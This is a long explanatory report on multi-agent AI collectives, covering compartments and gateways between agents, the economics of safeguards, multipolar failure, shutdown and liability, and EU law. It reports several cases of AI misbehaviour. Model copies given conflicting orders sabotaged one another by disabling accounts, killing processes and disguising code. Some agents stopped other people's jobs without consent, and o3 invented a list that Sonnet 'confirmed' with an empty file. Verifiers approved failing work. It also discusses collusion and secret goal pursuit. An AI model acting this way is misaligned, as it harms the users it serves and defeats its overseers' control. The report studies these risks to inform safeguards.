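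Agents that collaborate tend to converge on the same ideas too early. Lattimer and colleagues call the result an idea basin, a line of reasoning that the group settles into and doesn't leave. Isolated agents aren't under pressure to agree, but isolation probably hurts their performance in other ways. Nobody points out gaps in their proofs, and an agent with half a solution can't get the other half from another agent. Copies of one model may also settle into the same basin even when isolated.

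The phased organization explores alternatives and has a team check each promising answer. It beat the team of four by only about five problems, so the gap could shrink on a larger problem set. In another test, Lattimer and colleagues arranged the same ten agents either as one group or as separate teams. The better arrangement gained up to 13 points, and which one was better depended on the task, which is broadly consistent with Galbraith's argument.

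A boundary between agents therefore need not stay in place for the whole job. The firm could keep two analysis agents apart while each drafts a forecast, so that they think independently, and then let each read and criticize the other's draft once both are done.

Agents can also learn how to organize themselves. Zou (2026), in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, let teams develop rules for roles, phases and information flow from a few dozen practice problems. The teams averaged 66.7% on five tests in mathematics and physics. Their strongest member scored 48.8% alone and 58.7% when given as much computing as the whole team. Picking the best of the members' separate answers to each problem would have scored only 59.0%, so the teams must have solved some problems that no member could solve alone.

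Across eight tests, the gain was larger when a team was better at telling correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning (correlation 0.90). As with the defective safe, a team benefits from many attempts only if it can recognize the right one.

A comparison by Anthropic shows how hard it is to tell whether coordination itself caused a gain. Forty-five agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source programs for security flaws, while separate agents searched assigned parts of the same programs without communicating. With Claude Mythos Preview, the forum group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (9.9 per million), and the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million (3.2 per million).

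But about half of the group's flaws lay outside the core code, and the separate agents had been told to search the core code. Within the core code, the group found about 5 flaws per million tokens, which Anthropic regards as comparable to the separate agents' rate. Most of the group's apparent advantage came from its freedom to choose where to search. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so an owner who could afford both would gain by running both.

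The parts of a large program depend on one another, unlike flaws in different programs. When Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game for 12 hours, older models proposed hundreds of changes that clashed, and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted by hardly touching one another's files. They had divided themselves into compartments without being told to. Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got their changes accepted. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference. All the games were bad, so getting changes accepted is weak evidence of good work.

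### When one member holds the deciding fact

Compartments deliberately divide information, and a group can fail to recombine it even when its members are free to talk. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted for one. The facts all four agents shared favored the wrong option. Each agent also had facts the others lacked, and together these showed that the other option was better.

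When the facts were divided among the agents, groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the reasoning itself was easy. Like human groups, the agents either kept their own facts to themselves or gave way when the others seemed to agree.

Telling agents to trust a lone report would fix this, but it would also make them easier to mislead. In a companion test, an agent chose between options, such as two routes, using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, route-choice accuracy fell to 62% for the Sonnet models, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. An agent needs to listen to a colleague who alone has seen a footnote but doubt one whose reports contradict everyone else's.

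The firm could reduce the problem by sending all the evidence on a company to one agent, which makes the final choice. But that agent would then hold all the information the compartments were supposed to keep apart. A smaller step would be to have each extraction agent list anything unusual in its filings before the analysts start to discuss them, so that the analysts see the footnote about a changed accounting year before they reach a consensus.

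### One agent for each person

The agents in the tests described so far shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead studied agents that each served a different person while drawing on one resource. In 77 scenarios, it compared teams of these agents with a single agent that served everyone. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 as shares of the best possible outcome.

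| Shared resource | One agent for all | One agent per person | What helped the separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget for 4 to 16 researchers | 64% | 30% | An extra lead agent that ranked jobs by value |
| Calendar of a fully booked clinic | 84% | 71% | Firm rules for booking urgent patients |
| Queue for changes to a program before a deadline | 92% | 81% | A stated order of priority, with or without a lead |

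The agents with a shared budget did badly partly because many of them did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever took an action fell from 66% to 10%. No agent was responsible for deciding whose work mattered most. When a lead made those decisions, teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent that served everyone. Some GPT and Qwen agents instead stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. Those runs usually scored higher, but researchers whose jobs were stopped or cut back were worse off.

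At the clinic, an agent had to move a routine appointment to make room for an urgent patient. Opus 5's teams often offered the urgent patient a later day instead. When a patient's details arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the facts by the end in 80% of the team's missed cases, so the main fault was a failure to act. Three instructions raised the team's success rate to 95%: use same-day appointments for urgent patients, act on information from relatives, and book before ending the call. The agent that served everyone did not receive these instructions, so its 84% success rate is no longer a fair comparison.

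Cutting off messages between agents lowered performance in one setting and raised it in another. Among the Opus 5 agents sharing a computing budget, performance fell from 30% to 7%. At the clinic, it rose from about 70% to 81%, because the agents could still read shared patient notes and the calendar. A shared record can evidently replace messages when it holds the information the agents need. The firm could keep such a record behind a gateway and let its monitor read every entry.

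In a fourth setting, agents placed a group food order or booked a trip, and one person made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honored it about twice as often as the teams did. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent paid before reading it.

Paliskara and colleagues then reran the failed orders with software that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honored the request in 73% of reruns with the block and 46% without it. Letting only a lead agent pay made almost no difference. The block is the most useful of the fixes for a divided collective because it improves the result without giving anyone more access.

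Replacing all the agents with one would remove the compartments, but a single agent also performs worse as it serves more users. According to *Org-Agent* (2026), an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, lost 4.6 points per additional user when scheduling meetings, while a system designed for organizations lost 1.7.

Agents do much worse when people give them incompatible orders. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same server program, each in a different programming language, without telling any copy about the other two. The copies assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed rival programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's.

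Anthropic ran this test 120 times per model. Copies of Mythos 5 reached a truce 98% of the time, whereas copies of Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 usually either decided the matter by force or reached no settlement at all. Some Mythos 5 agents agreed to test which version ran best, and the losers gave up. This deal stopped the fighting, but two of the three users lost what they had asked for. A boundary that let only one agent change the server would have helped, because the others would have had to report the conflict to a person.

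### Boundaries that software enforces

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much performance a team loses when its stated boundaries are enforced, which none of the experiments above did. It used programming and data tasks split among three roles. The planner reads the full requirements but can't edit files. The executor edits the files but sees only a short brief and whatever the planner passes on. The verifier reads the requirements and the executor's evidence, then accepts or rejects the work.

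In one version, the agents were told to keep to their roles but shared tools and messages. In another, each agent worked in a separate container that blocked everything outside its role. Across 400 runs, the success rates did not differ significantly. Enforcement reduced the verifiers' attempts to edit the code from 256 to 72. The containers interfered with the work less than the information-flow rules, which caused agents to fail many of their tasks. This is probably because the containers followed a division of labor the team was already using. The test covered only 25 tasks, so it could have missed a modest drop in success.

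It was less clear whether using roles at all was worthwhile. Over 155 tasks, the full team scored only 0.5 points more than one agent with full access, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team scored 15.7 points higher on the fifth of tasks where the single agent did worst, but 7 to 10 points lower on the three-fifths where the single agent did best.

Some of that pattern would appear even if the team and the single agent were equally good. A task falls in the bottom fifth partly because the single agent had bad luck with it, and the team is unlikely to have the same bad luck. The real benefit on hard tasks and harm on easy ones are therefore probably smaller than these figures.

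Lost information and unreliable verifiers limited the team's performance. The planners' messages contained 79% of the critical terms in the requirements, but only 24% of those terms appeared in the executors' work. The true loss is smaller, because an executor can follow a requirement without repeating its words. When verifiers gave a verdict on work that had failed the automatic tests, they approved it 49% of the time. Removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points, so a role meant to provide safety can lower performance while adding little safety.

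Anthropic found that groups of agents with different roles, working in simulated consultancies and software teams, reached more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did.

### Teams of people and agents

Much less is known about mixed teams. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Lakhani, 2026) describes a field experiment at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble, in which people working alone with AI developed product ideas about as good as those of two-person teams without it. The AI seems to have supplied part of what a colleague would have contributed, which suggests that a person inside one of the firm's compartments may need less contact with the other teams. But the AI in the experiment answered questions in a chat, whereas the firm's agents act on their own.

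People who share a task with agents may also stop contributing. Kim, Kim and colleagues ran 40 sessions in which people either took on the planner, executor and verifier roles or did the whole job. People working alone went through the task directly, while teams of people put a lot of effort into finding out what their teammates knew. People paired with agents often just approved the agents' work quickly. Such a team gets little from its human member's judgment, but a success rate would not show this because the agents may be right most of the time.

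Managing a team is still hard for an AI agent. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) tested managers based on GPT-5, which broke goals into tasks and assigned them to human and AI workers in 20 simulated workflows. The managers struggled to finish the work, respect the constraints and keep to a reasonable time all at once. GPT-5 is well behind today's models, so newer managers may do better.

### Which work to divide

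These experiments used different models and tests, and few of them varied the boundaries alone. They still support a rough sorting.

| Effect of division | Kind of work | Boundary that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Costs little | Separate items with results in a fixed form, such as figures from different filings | Keep agents apart and pass on only finished results |
| Helps | Problems that one agent usually fails, with several lines to explore and a way to recognize a good answer, such as hard proofs or broad financial research | Keep agents apart at first, then let them check one another |
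| Ruins the result | Short chains in which every step depends on the last, or decisions whose key facts are spread among agents that can't or don't combine them | Keep the work in one compartment and guard its contact with the outside |

A large project can contain all of these. The 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem worked on separate parts, but they needed a shared database to build on one another's results.

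An owner can find out where a particular task belongs with a measure from Kim, Kim and colleagues. It compares the divided team with one agent that has everything and one that lacks the restricted information:

(team − restricted agent)/(unrestricted agent − restricted agent).

Suppose the firm repeats 100 past forecasts. An agent with all the documents gets 80 right, an agent with only the tables gets 50, and the divided team gets 71. The team therefore achieves (71 − 50)/(80 − 50), or 70%, of the improvement that comes from having all the documents, and gets nine fewer forecasts right because of the boundary. If adding a space for unusual footnotes to extraction's form raises the team's score to 78, the firm can keep the boundary. If nothing closes the gap, extraction and analysis belong in one compartment, and the firm has to rely more on the gateway between that compartment and delivery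 for protection.

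## Whether safeguarded collectives can compete

A boundary that leaves the imaginary firm with nine fewer correct forecasts in every hundred is less of a disadvantage if its rivals have similar boundaries. A rival that lets its agents share everything and skips the checks can deliver sooner and charge less. Clients then have to decide whether the firm's safeguards are worth paying for, which they may be unable to judge.

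### When clients can't see what they are buying

Tomašev and colleagues describe this as adverse selection. Safety checks use computing power and slow an agent down, so a safer agent may lose work to one without them. The economist George Akerlof explained the mechanism in 1970 with the example of used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay only an average price, which is too little for the owners of good cars, so those owners don't sell.

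Suppose a carefully checked report is worth €1,000 to a client and costs €880 to produce. An unchecked one, which is more likely to mislead, is worth €700 and costs €650. The checked report creates more value, €120 compared with €50. But if half of all firms check their work and clients can't tell which half, a client will pay at most the average value, €850. Firms that check lose at least €30 on every report until they close or stop checking. After that, no client will pay more than €700.

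Checking can survive if at least 60% of firms do it, because the average value of a report then reaches €880, enough to cover the cost of producing a checked one. It still isn't secure, because a firm can earn more by secretly stopping. If 80% of firms check and the price is €940, stopping raises a firm's profit from €60 to €290 per report.

Agents can select against safety in the same way when they hire other agents. The hiring agent sees each bidder's price and speed but not which safety checks the bidder runs, and it may choose between bidders thousands of times a day. Tomašev and colleagues would let certified agents charge more, though they concede that the costs and risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance.

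Clients eventually notice ordinary errors, such as forecasts that keep turning out wrong, but the risk of a rare disaster is much harder to judge from experience. A firm with a 1% chance each year of leaking all its clients' data has a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years. A firm ten times as safe has a 99% chance, so a client can learn little from a clean record about which of the two it has hired.

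### Ten years of slower growth

A simple model shows how fast a safeguarded side could lose ground. Let *c* be the growth that safeguards cost each year, and *l* the share of its business that an unguarded rival expects to lose each year to accidents, theft and lawsuits. The two sides start with equal shares of the market and otherwise grow at the same rate. After *t* years the safeguarded side's share is

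1/[1 + ((1 − *l*)/(1 − *c*))^*t*].

If *c* is 5% and *l* is 1%, the rival gains by a factor of 0.99/0.95, or 1.042, each year. Over ten years that compounds to 1.51, and the safeguarded side's share falls to 1/2.51, or 40%.

| Rival's expected loss per year | Safeguarded share after 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 22% |
| 3% | 45% | 35% |
| 5% | 50% | 50% |
| 8% | 58% | 72% |
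| 10% | 63% | 84% |

The safeguarded side gains only if the rival itself bears losses of more than 5%. If the rival's leaks cost its clients far more than that but the rival pays only 1%, the safeguarded side still shrinks, even though its safeguards may save more than they cost. Liability law partly determines how much of the harm the rival pays for.

The model assumes that safeguards slow growth every year, but the experiments on divided teams measured how many tasks a team completed at a single point in time. A one-time loss does much less damage than a yearly one. If safeguards make the firm 5% smaller at the start but don't slow its growth afterward, it begins with 49% of the market. If its rival then loses 1% a year, the firm overtakes the rival in the sixth year. A lower success rate does slow growth every year if the firm would have invested the lost profits in growing.

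The model also spreads the rival's losses evenly over time. Suppose instead that the rival has a 1% chance each year of a disaster that puts it out of business. After ten years, there is a 90% chance that the rival has survived, which leaves the safeguarded firm with only 37% of the market, and a 10% chance that the rival has failed and the safeguarded firm has the whole market. The safeguarded firm's average share is 43%, a little higher than with steady losses, but most observers would see ten years in which caution seemed to be a mistake. If the disaster also harmed the safeguarded firm or its clients, winning the rival's customers would do little to make up for the harm.

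Safeguards may also bring in business. If fewer errors and more loyal clients restore 4.5 of the 5 points of lost growth, the net loss is 0.5%, and the safeguarded side rises to 51% in ten years even against a rival that loses only 1%.

### Whether shared goals beat division

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai (2019) argued that a unified group of AIs could have an advantage over a divided one even if neither took any risks. Companies gain from size because they can spread fixed costs, and because merged companies can supply each other at cost. They stop growing when coordinating more people becomes too expensive. Much of that expense comes from people wanting different things, so managers have to audit their staff and departments have to bargain with one another. A company whose AGI workers were all loyal to one person would avoid most of this expense.

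Suppose the firm's analysis team would gain 80 credits from a dataset that the sourcing team can supply for 30. If each team keeps its own profits, the sourcing team may ask for 100, and then neither team gets any of the 50-credit gain. Teams with the same goal could tell each other the two figures.

Dai thought some countries might put their whole economy under one AGI and outcompete countries that refused. He also expected pressure to replace separate AI services, such as those Drexler proposed, with a single AGI.

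Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that workers with identical goals would still have to communicate. In his experience of large companies, disagreeing with the company's plan was less of a problem than understanding it, because the plan was so large and complex. Dai answered that the company could run each division almost as a separate business, while a chief executive looked for the few occasions when coordination would be worthwhile. Shah came to agree that conflicting goals were the larger problem, though Dai remained somewhat unsure.

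Shah also doubted that countries face much selection for efficiency, because governments can forbid mergers and a country with a less efficient economy doesn't vanish. Dai replied that such a country would lose bargaining power and might face military pressure. Ngo objected that AGIs may differ so much in intelligence that coordination costs hardly matter. He also asked how anyone would know that a single AGI was aligned before giving it all of a country's resources.

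Dai's answer to Shah supports the case for compartments. If divisions can work almost independently with little loss of efficiency, gateways between them should also reduce efficiency only slightly. A compartmentalized collective still has to pay for audits of members that may be disloyal, and a unified rival saves that money only if its members are loyal. Using copies of one model doesn't guarantee loyalty. When Anthropic gave three copies conflicting instructions about one server, they sabotaged one another.

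Copies that agree can all be wrong together, and Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that their agreement then looks like confirmation. In a passage of *Superintelligence* quoted in the discussion of Dai's post, Bostrom observed that an AI with perfectly loyal parts could more easily pursue long-term goals in secret, because no part would inform on it as a disgruntled employee might.

### Competition among well-behaved companies

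Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes how competition could displace people without any one company being responsible. In one of its stories, software that advises managers becomes good enough to replace them. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so almost all adopt it. The most automated companies trade among themselves faster than regulators can follow, and form a "production web" that needs nothing from other companies. Goods are so cheap and plentiful that nobody can prove harm in court. By the time people realize that the companies don't serve their long-term interests, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

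In a second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate to keep up, and countries with strict rules relax them or lose influence. All the versions end the same way. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person soon catches up. Fixing or closing one company would likewise leave the others on the same course, so people would also have to reduce the pressure to compete.

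Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted this could happen if each company's AI really served its shareholders. Such a company could automate fully and invest as much as any rival, then spend the proceeds on whatever its shareholders wanted, including food and clean air. An AI chief executive that foresaw a disaster would tell the board. Christiano therefore thought the story depended on individual AIs failing to do what their owners wanted.

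Critch replied that boards would give up control step by step. At first the AI executive would meet the board regularly to check that its decisions matched the board's wishes. The meetings would slow the company down, so the board would tell the executive to act without them, even after it warned that its decisions would suit the board less well. Every board might prefer that all companies kept the meetings, but none would want to be the only one that did. The firm's director would face the same choice if clients began leaving because approvals took too long. Obedient agents would not prevent this, because they would remove the gateway when the director told them to.

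The two also disagreed about how much a company gains by neglecting people. Suppose two groups of companies start with equal assets and earn 20% a year on them. One reinvests everything, while the other spends a twentieth of its earnings on people's welfare and so grows by 19%. The second group's share of the total falls from 50% to 48% after ten years and 40% after fifty. But its assets and its annual spending on people both grow to 5.7 times their original size in the first ten years.

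This supports Christiano's view that caring for people need not cost much. A smaller share of a much richer world could still leave people better off, unless the other group used its lead to seize resources or win a war. But land and fresh water don't grow with the economy, so even peaceful rivals could outbid people for them. Critch also worried about the early stages, when advantages might each be too small for governments to act on but would add up.

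### Which values competition might preserve

Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* raised the fear that fierce competition among AIs would eliminate every value that doesn't help them gain power. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (Beren Millidge, 2026), the text of a December 2025 talk, argues that competition can also create values. Plankton compete intensely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single species has replaced the others, because energy spent on one ability isn't available for another, and when one species becomes common, others evolve to counter it.

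A group that works together can outcompete individuals who fight one another. Millidge thinks human affection evolved partly for this reason, and anger partly to punish cheats. Similar values could arise among AIs under six conditions. The last column of the table below combines Millidge's concerns about AI with the effects of the safeguards in a divided collective.

| Condition | Why it favors cooperation | What could undermine it |
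|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A coalition can restrain any one member | One agent, or a merged group, far outgrows the rest |
| Gains from trade | Both sides can benefit | Each agent cares about only one thing |
| A need to prevent cheating | Agents develop norms against it | Perfect monitoring makes such norms unnecessary |
| Memory and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | Agents start each job without memories |
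| Enough communication | Agents can negotiate | Gateways allow only narrow messages |
| Limited computing power | Agents need general rules such as "don't steal" | Agents can calculate when stealing pays |

Several of these conditions also make collusion easier. A designer who erases memories and narrows channels to prevent collusion also removes some of the reasons for honest cooperation. A heavily divided collective would therefore have to rely more on enforced rules and less on good habits members develop by dealing with one another.

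Even where the conditions hold, AIs might cooperate only among themselves. One commenter on the talk compared AIs to corporations, which can build reputations and keep agreements without anyone caring about them for their own sake. Another argued that cooperation that ends as soon as it stops being useful is not real friendship. Millidge accepted that the cooperation might not include people. The first condition on the list implies that people are more likely to be included while they still hold comparable power, which is a reason for them to keep control of money and access.

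### How division can pay for itself

Compartments can save a company money by limiting the damage from a break-in. In the earlier example, an attacker had a 2% chance of taking over each of the firm's twelve agents. If that is the chance per year, the firm should expect 2.58 data stores to be exposed each year when all its agents share, and 0.71 with four compartments. If the compartments cost 5% of growth and prevent 1.88 exposures a year, they pay for themselves once each exposed store costs the firm more than about 2.7% (5/1.88) of its value.

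The case for compartments is stronger if losing every store at once would ruin the firm. With free sharing, the firm would have a 9% chance of going ten years without such a loss. With four compartments, it would almost certainly avoid one over the same period, provided that the gateways held and no single flaw affected all the agents.

Division also protects a company's methods from rivals. A thief who gets into the extraction team might copy its way of reading filings, but would still lack the client list and the forecasting programs. A company without internal boundaries could lose everything that sets it apart in one theft.

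Some clients may insist that their information be kept separate from other clients' information. The firm can serve both Bank A and Bank B by giving each its own copy of the analysis agent. A rival whose agents share one memory has to turn one of the banks away, so in this case the safeguard brings in revenue.

Repairs are also easier if each team hands over its work in a fixed form. Suppose the firm wants to choose among three new models for each of its four teams. It needs 12 tests if it can test each team's output separately, but it may have to test all 81 combinations if any team's choice could affect how well the others work. When a forecast is wrong, the tables and notes recorded at each gateway also show where the error first appeared. Tomašev and colleagues similarly suggest that a system of many agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can regulate the dealings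 between agents without understanding what goes on inside each one.

Safeguards can even make work faster by reducing the need for human approval. In tests by Kolluri and colleagues, information-flow controls roughly doubled the share of tasks that an agent could finish without asking anyone. An unguarded rival would have to stop for approval more often, unless it dropped human approvals and accepted more risk in exchange for speed.

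### What companies have done

Anthropic's conduct in 2025 and 2026 gives some evidence for both sides. Its sandbox for Claude Code made the product safer and more convenient. The company added other safeguards, such as automatic blocking in high-risk evaluations and the checkpoint in Claude Cowork, after something had gone wrong.

Anthropic also let its safeguards fall behind when it made new training environments faster than it could vet them. Experienced users of Claude Code loosen controls too, automatically approving more actions than new users do.

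Payment companies have had a commercial reason to build safeguards, because purchase records like those in the AP2 standard make strangers more willing to trade. As with the sandbox, the companies that pay for this safeguard also benefit from it. A similar motive is harder to find for safeguards that mainly protect outsiders, which the growth model predicts will be the most neglected.

These cases are few, and most come from one company's account of itself. None shows how many customers left or stayed because of a safeguard. The company could measure this among its own clients by selling all new clients the same reports at the same price, but giving only half of them a record of the checks behind each report. If more of the clients who received the record renewed, the company would know that clients value the checks when they can see them. To find out whether clients would also accept the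 delay caused by checking, it could offer a faster, unchecked draft at a discount and count how many chose it.

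## Who sets the boundaries and who answers for harm

The imaginary firm can choose on its own to show clients a record of its checks, but it can't control how its suppliers' and clients' agents behave. What an owner can control depends on whose agents interact. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, written for the Australian government in August 2026, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at the Gradient Institute distinguish three tiers by the rules all the agents share.

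| Tier | Example | Who can impose a boundary | Basis for trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organization governs every agent | Extraction sends a table to analysis | The firm | The firm set up both agents |
| Federated governance: several organizations accept shared rules | Sourcing buys filings from a vendor's agent in a marketplace | Each organization for its own agents, and the marketplace for dealings between them | The marketplace vouches for its members |
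| Open environment: no common authority | An unknown agent emails delivery with an offer | Each organization, for its own agents only | Whatever claims the firm can verify |

An organization can leave the first tier without noticing. For example, if a client starts sending its questions through an AI assistant, the firm's delivery agents are dealing with an agent the firm doesn't govern.

### What each tier leaves unsolved

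A single owner can apply most of the safeguards described so far. But Reid and colleagues point out that nobody has a good way to test a whole group of agents before deploying it. The agents adapt to one another, and the same starting point can lead to different results on each run. Risk assessors also expect a complete list of what a system might do, which nobody can write for a general-purpose agent. Many systems therefore never get beyond trials, and owners usually get the rest approved by limiting them to routine procedures.

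When several organizations share rules, they can still read the same form differently. Suppose an order form reads "coffee", "03-07-2026" and "18". The buyer's agent means 18 bags on March 7, but the supplier's agent understands 18 crates on July 3. To prevent this, the organizations have to agree on what each field means, and the marketplace's software has to enforce the format. Some rules must bind every organization because few would adopt them alone. For instance, agents that collude over prices earn money for their owners, so an owner has little reason to look for collusion. Reid and colleagues warn that identity systems from different software vendors may not work together, and that competing organizations still lack a realistic shared environment for testing their agents.

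Without a common authority, the firm may not know how many parties it is dealing with. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers found only about 17,000 people behind them, or one for every 88 agents. An owner with that many accounts could use some of them to praise the others, so a good reputation would prove little.

Reid and colleagues describe two ways for the firm to operate in such a place. It can give its exposed agents narrow tasks and few tools, which makes them less useful, or it can join voluntary identity and reputation schemes run by several independent bodies. These schemes are still immature, and the agents they are meant to check can manipulate them.

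### Four powers to assign

In any tier, somebody has to set the boundaries between compartments, open the gateways, stop the agents in an emergency and check on whoever does these jobs. The firm's director could hold all four powers, but then nobody could catch the director's mistakes or abuses.

Whoever sets a compartment's boundaries chooses what other people will not see. If the director's pay depends on sales, the director could cite confidentiality to restrict client complaints to the delivery team, and the accountant would never learn that forecasts were failing. This boundary would satisfy the principle of least privilege, since the accountant can prepare forecasts without reading complaints. As a safeguard, the firm could show the accountant a list of the items in each compartment, but not the items themselves, and let an outsider settle disputes about access.

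An agent's permission to pass through a gateway can remain in effect after the reason for it is gone. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorizes its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then realizes it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start of the negotiation, so it agrees to a price above $10,000. The supplier may already have acted on the deal, and the company can undo it only through the marketplace's dispute process. Software should therefore check permission each time an agent acts.

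A gateway that many firms share gives its holder much more power. Suppose 100 firms depend on one marketplace, and moving to another would cost each of them €200,000. The marketplace can overcharge each firm by almost €200,000, or nearly €20 million in total, before leaving becomes worthwhile. If common standards cut the cost of moving to €20,000 per firm, the maximum total overcharge falls to about €2 million. Ngo's plan to rent out collectives on cloud computers would put the cloud provider in a similar position. The holder of a gateway can also study its customers' dealings and favor its own agents.

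A shutdown order can stop a collective only if it reaches every agent. If a lead agent has started ten helpers and each helper has started ten more, shutting down only the lead leaves 110 agents running. Reid and colleagues suggest passing shutdown orders down the whole chain and having every agent expire after a set time in case an order fails to arrive. In a marketplace, each firm can stop only its own agents, so the members have to agree beforehand on who may suspend everyone's, while in an open environment nobody has the power to suspend every agent.

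People may also hesitate to use their power to halt the agents. An accountant who does so on the busiest day of the year will need protection from a director who wanted the reports issued.

The person who reviews these decisions should not depend on the people who make them. A reviewer whom the director can dismiss has a reason to find nothing wrong. The firm's owners could instead appoint an outside auditor who reports to them and receives a copy of the logs that the director can't edit. A court can hear complaints against the director, the owners or the auditor, so the chain of reviewers can end there. This arrangement can still fail if the firm provides most of the auditor's income.

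### Liability when nobody caused the harm alone

Suppose a client loses €200,000 because the firm's report understated a company's debt. The client's contract is with the firm, so the client doesn't have to find out which agent misread the filing. If the firm broke the contract, it owes compensation, subject to any limits in the terms. An agent has no money of its own and nobody can sue it, so responsibility falls on people and organizations.

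The firm still needs to trace the cause to fix it. Reid and colleagues describe three ways tracing can fail: the records may be incomplete, complete records may not show which step was decisive, or no single step may have been decisive because many reasonable actions combined to cause the harm.

One example comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look it up, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist. One could blame o3 for inventing the list, Sonnet for creating the file, the other agents for trusting it, or the operators for allowing unsourced files.

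Larger groups are harder still to trace. According to *Flag Game* (2026), which proposes ways to study groups of agents experimentally, the agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face exchanged more than 70,000 messages. At a minute per message, one person would need about 29 working weeks to read them. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest assigning accountability to roles in advance, such as the owner of a system or the person who approved it, so that the firm knows who must answer for a failure before it has worked out the cause.

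Roles inside one firm don't settle who pays for harm when the agents belong to different companies. Suppose ten companies' agents react to the same news by selling the same share, and the price crashes, though any six of the sales would have been enough to cause the crash. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's action. Here it would have, because if any one company had held back, the other nine would still have caused the crash. Courts have made exceptions, for instance when two fires merge and burn down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed. But no single sale could have caused this crash alone, so that exception does not clearly apply.

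If a court holds all ten companies responsible for €1 million in losses, it could make each pay €100,000. If four are bankrupt, the victims recover only €600,000. Under joint and several liability, victims can claim the full sum from any of the companies, and those that pay can try to recover shares from the others. The six solvent companies would end up paying about €167,000 each, and the victims would recover everything.

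Neither rule gives a company much reason to prevent the crash on its own. Suppose a €300,000 system that pauses trading could have prevented it. No company liable for €100,000, or even €167,000, would have paid for that system alone. The exchange would have installed the system if it had been liable for the whole €1 million. But an exchange that bears all the risk also has a reason to exclude small or unfamiliar traders, and a justification for controlling the rest more tightly.

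*Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes another gap. A deal binds the person who authorized an agent to make it, but when thousands of agents bargain, they settle on usual prices and standard terms that nobody authorized. In a related experiment, Baronchelli and colleagues rewarded pairs of agents for choosing the same name. The population could develop a strong preference for one name even though no agent showed that preference individually. An investigator who examined every agent separately could therefore miss the cause of the group's behavior.

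Another approach is to hold the group itself responsible. Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A: Christian List on Swarms*, discuss List's view that companies and states are agents with their own goals, and ask whether swarms could be too. The law can hold a company responsible partly because it has a registered name, assets and directors. A swarm may have none of these. If the law let owners shift liability to a swarm with €500 in its account, a client who lost €200,000 could recover only €500.

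### What the law requires now

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something goes wrong, stay aware that they may trust its output too readily, override that output and stop the system. Under Article 26, an organization that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

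The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties in July 2026. The new start date is December 2, 2027 for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk because of their use, and August 2, 2028 for those that form part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The first group includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

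Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Article 14 would probably not apply to the imaginary firm at all, because its agents assess companies and the Act's rule on credit covers only assessments of people.

The Act regulates AI systems and contains little about groups of them. If one company sells several agents as a single credit-scoring product, regulators could reasonably treat the product as one system. The law is less suited to separate systems that affect the same people. In the earlier lending example, four agents each kept the gap in approval rates within the limit, but the combined gap exceeded it. If a different organization ran each agent, all four agents could have capable overseers, but none of the overseers would see the combined gap. The 2026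 amendment lists "Agentic AI" only among the technologies that inspection bodies can apply to assess. It creates no separate duty to oversee a collective.

Other laws deal with compensation. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software that reaches the market after December 9, 2026, and allows victims to hold several responsible companies jointly liable. It protects people who suffer injury, property damage or loss of personal data, so it would not help a company that lost money on a bad forecast. In California, a law in force since January 2026 prevents companies from arguing in their defense that an AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that their AI caused the harm, and causation is difficult to establish when many agents were involved.

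### Five proposals for regulators

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection: market rules, safer individual agents, monitoring and regulation. The table compares the regulatory measures they propose with those that already exist. Several of the existing measures come from Reid and colleagues.

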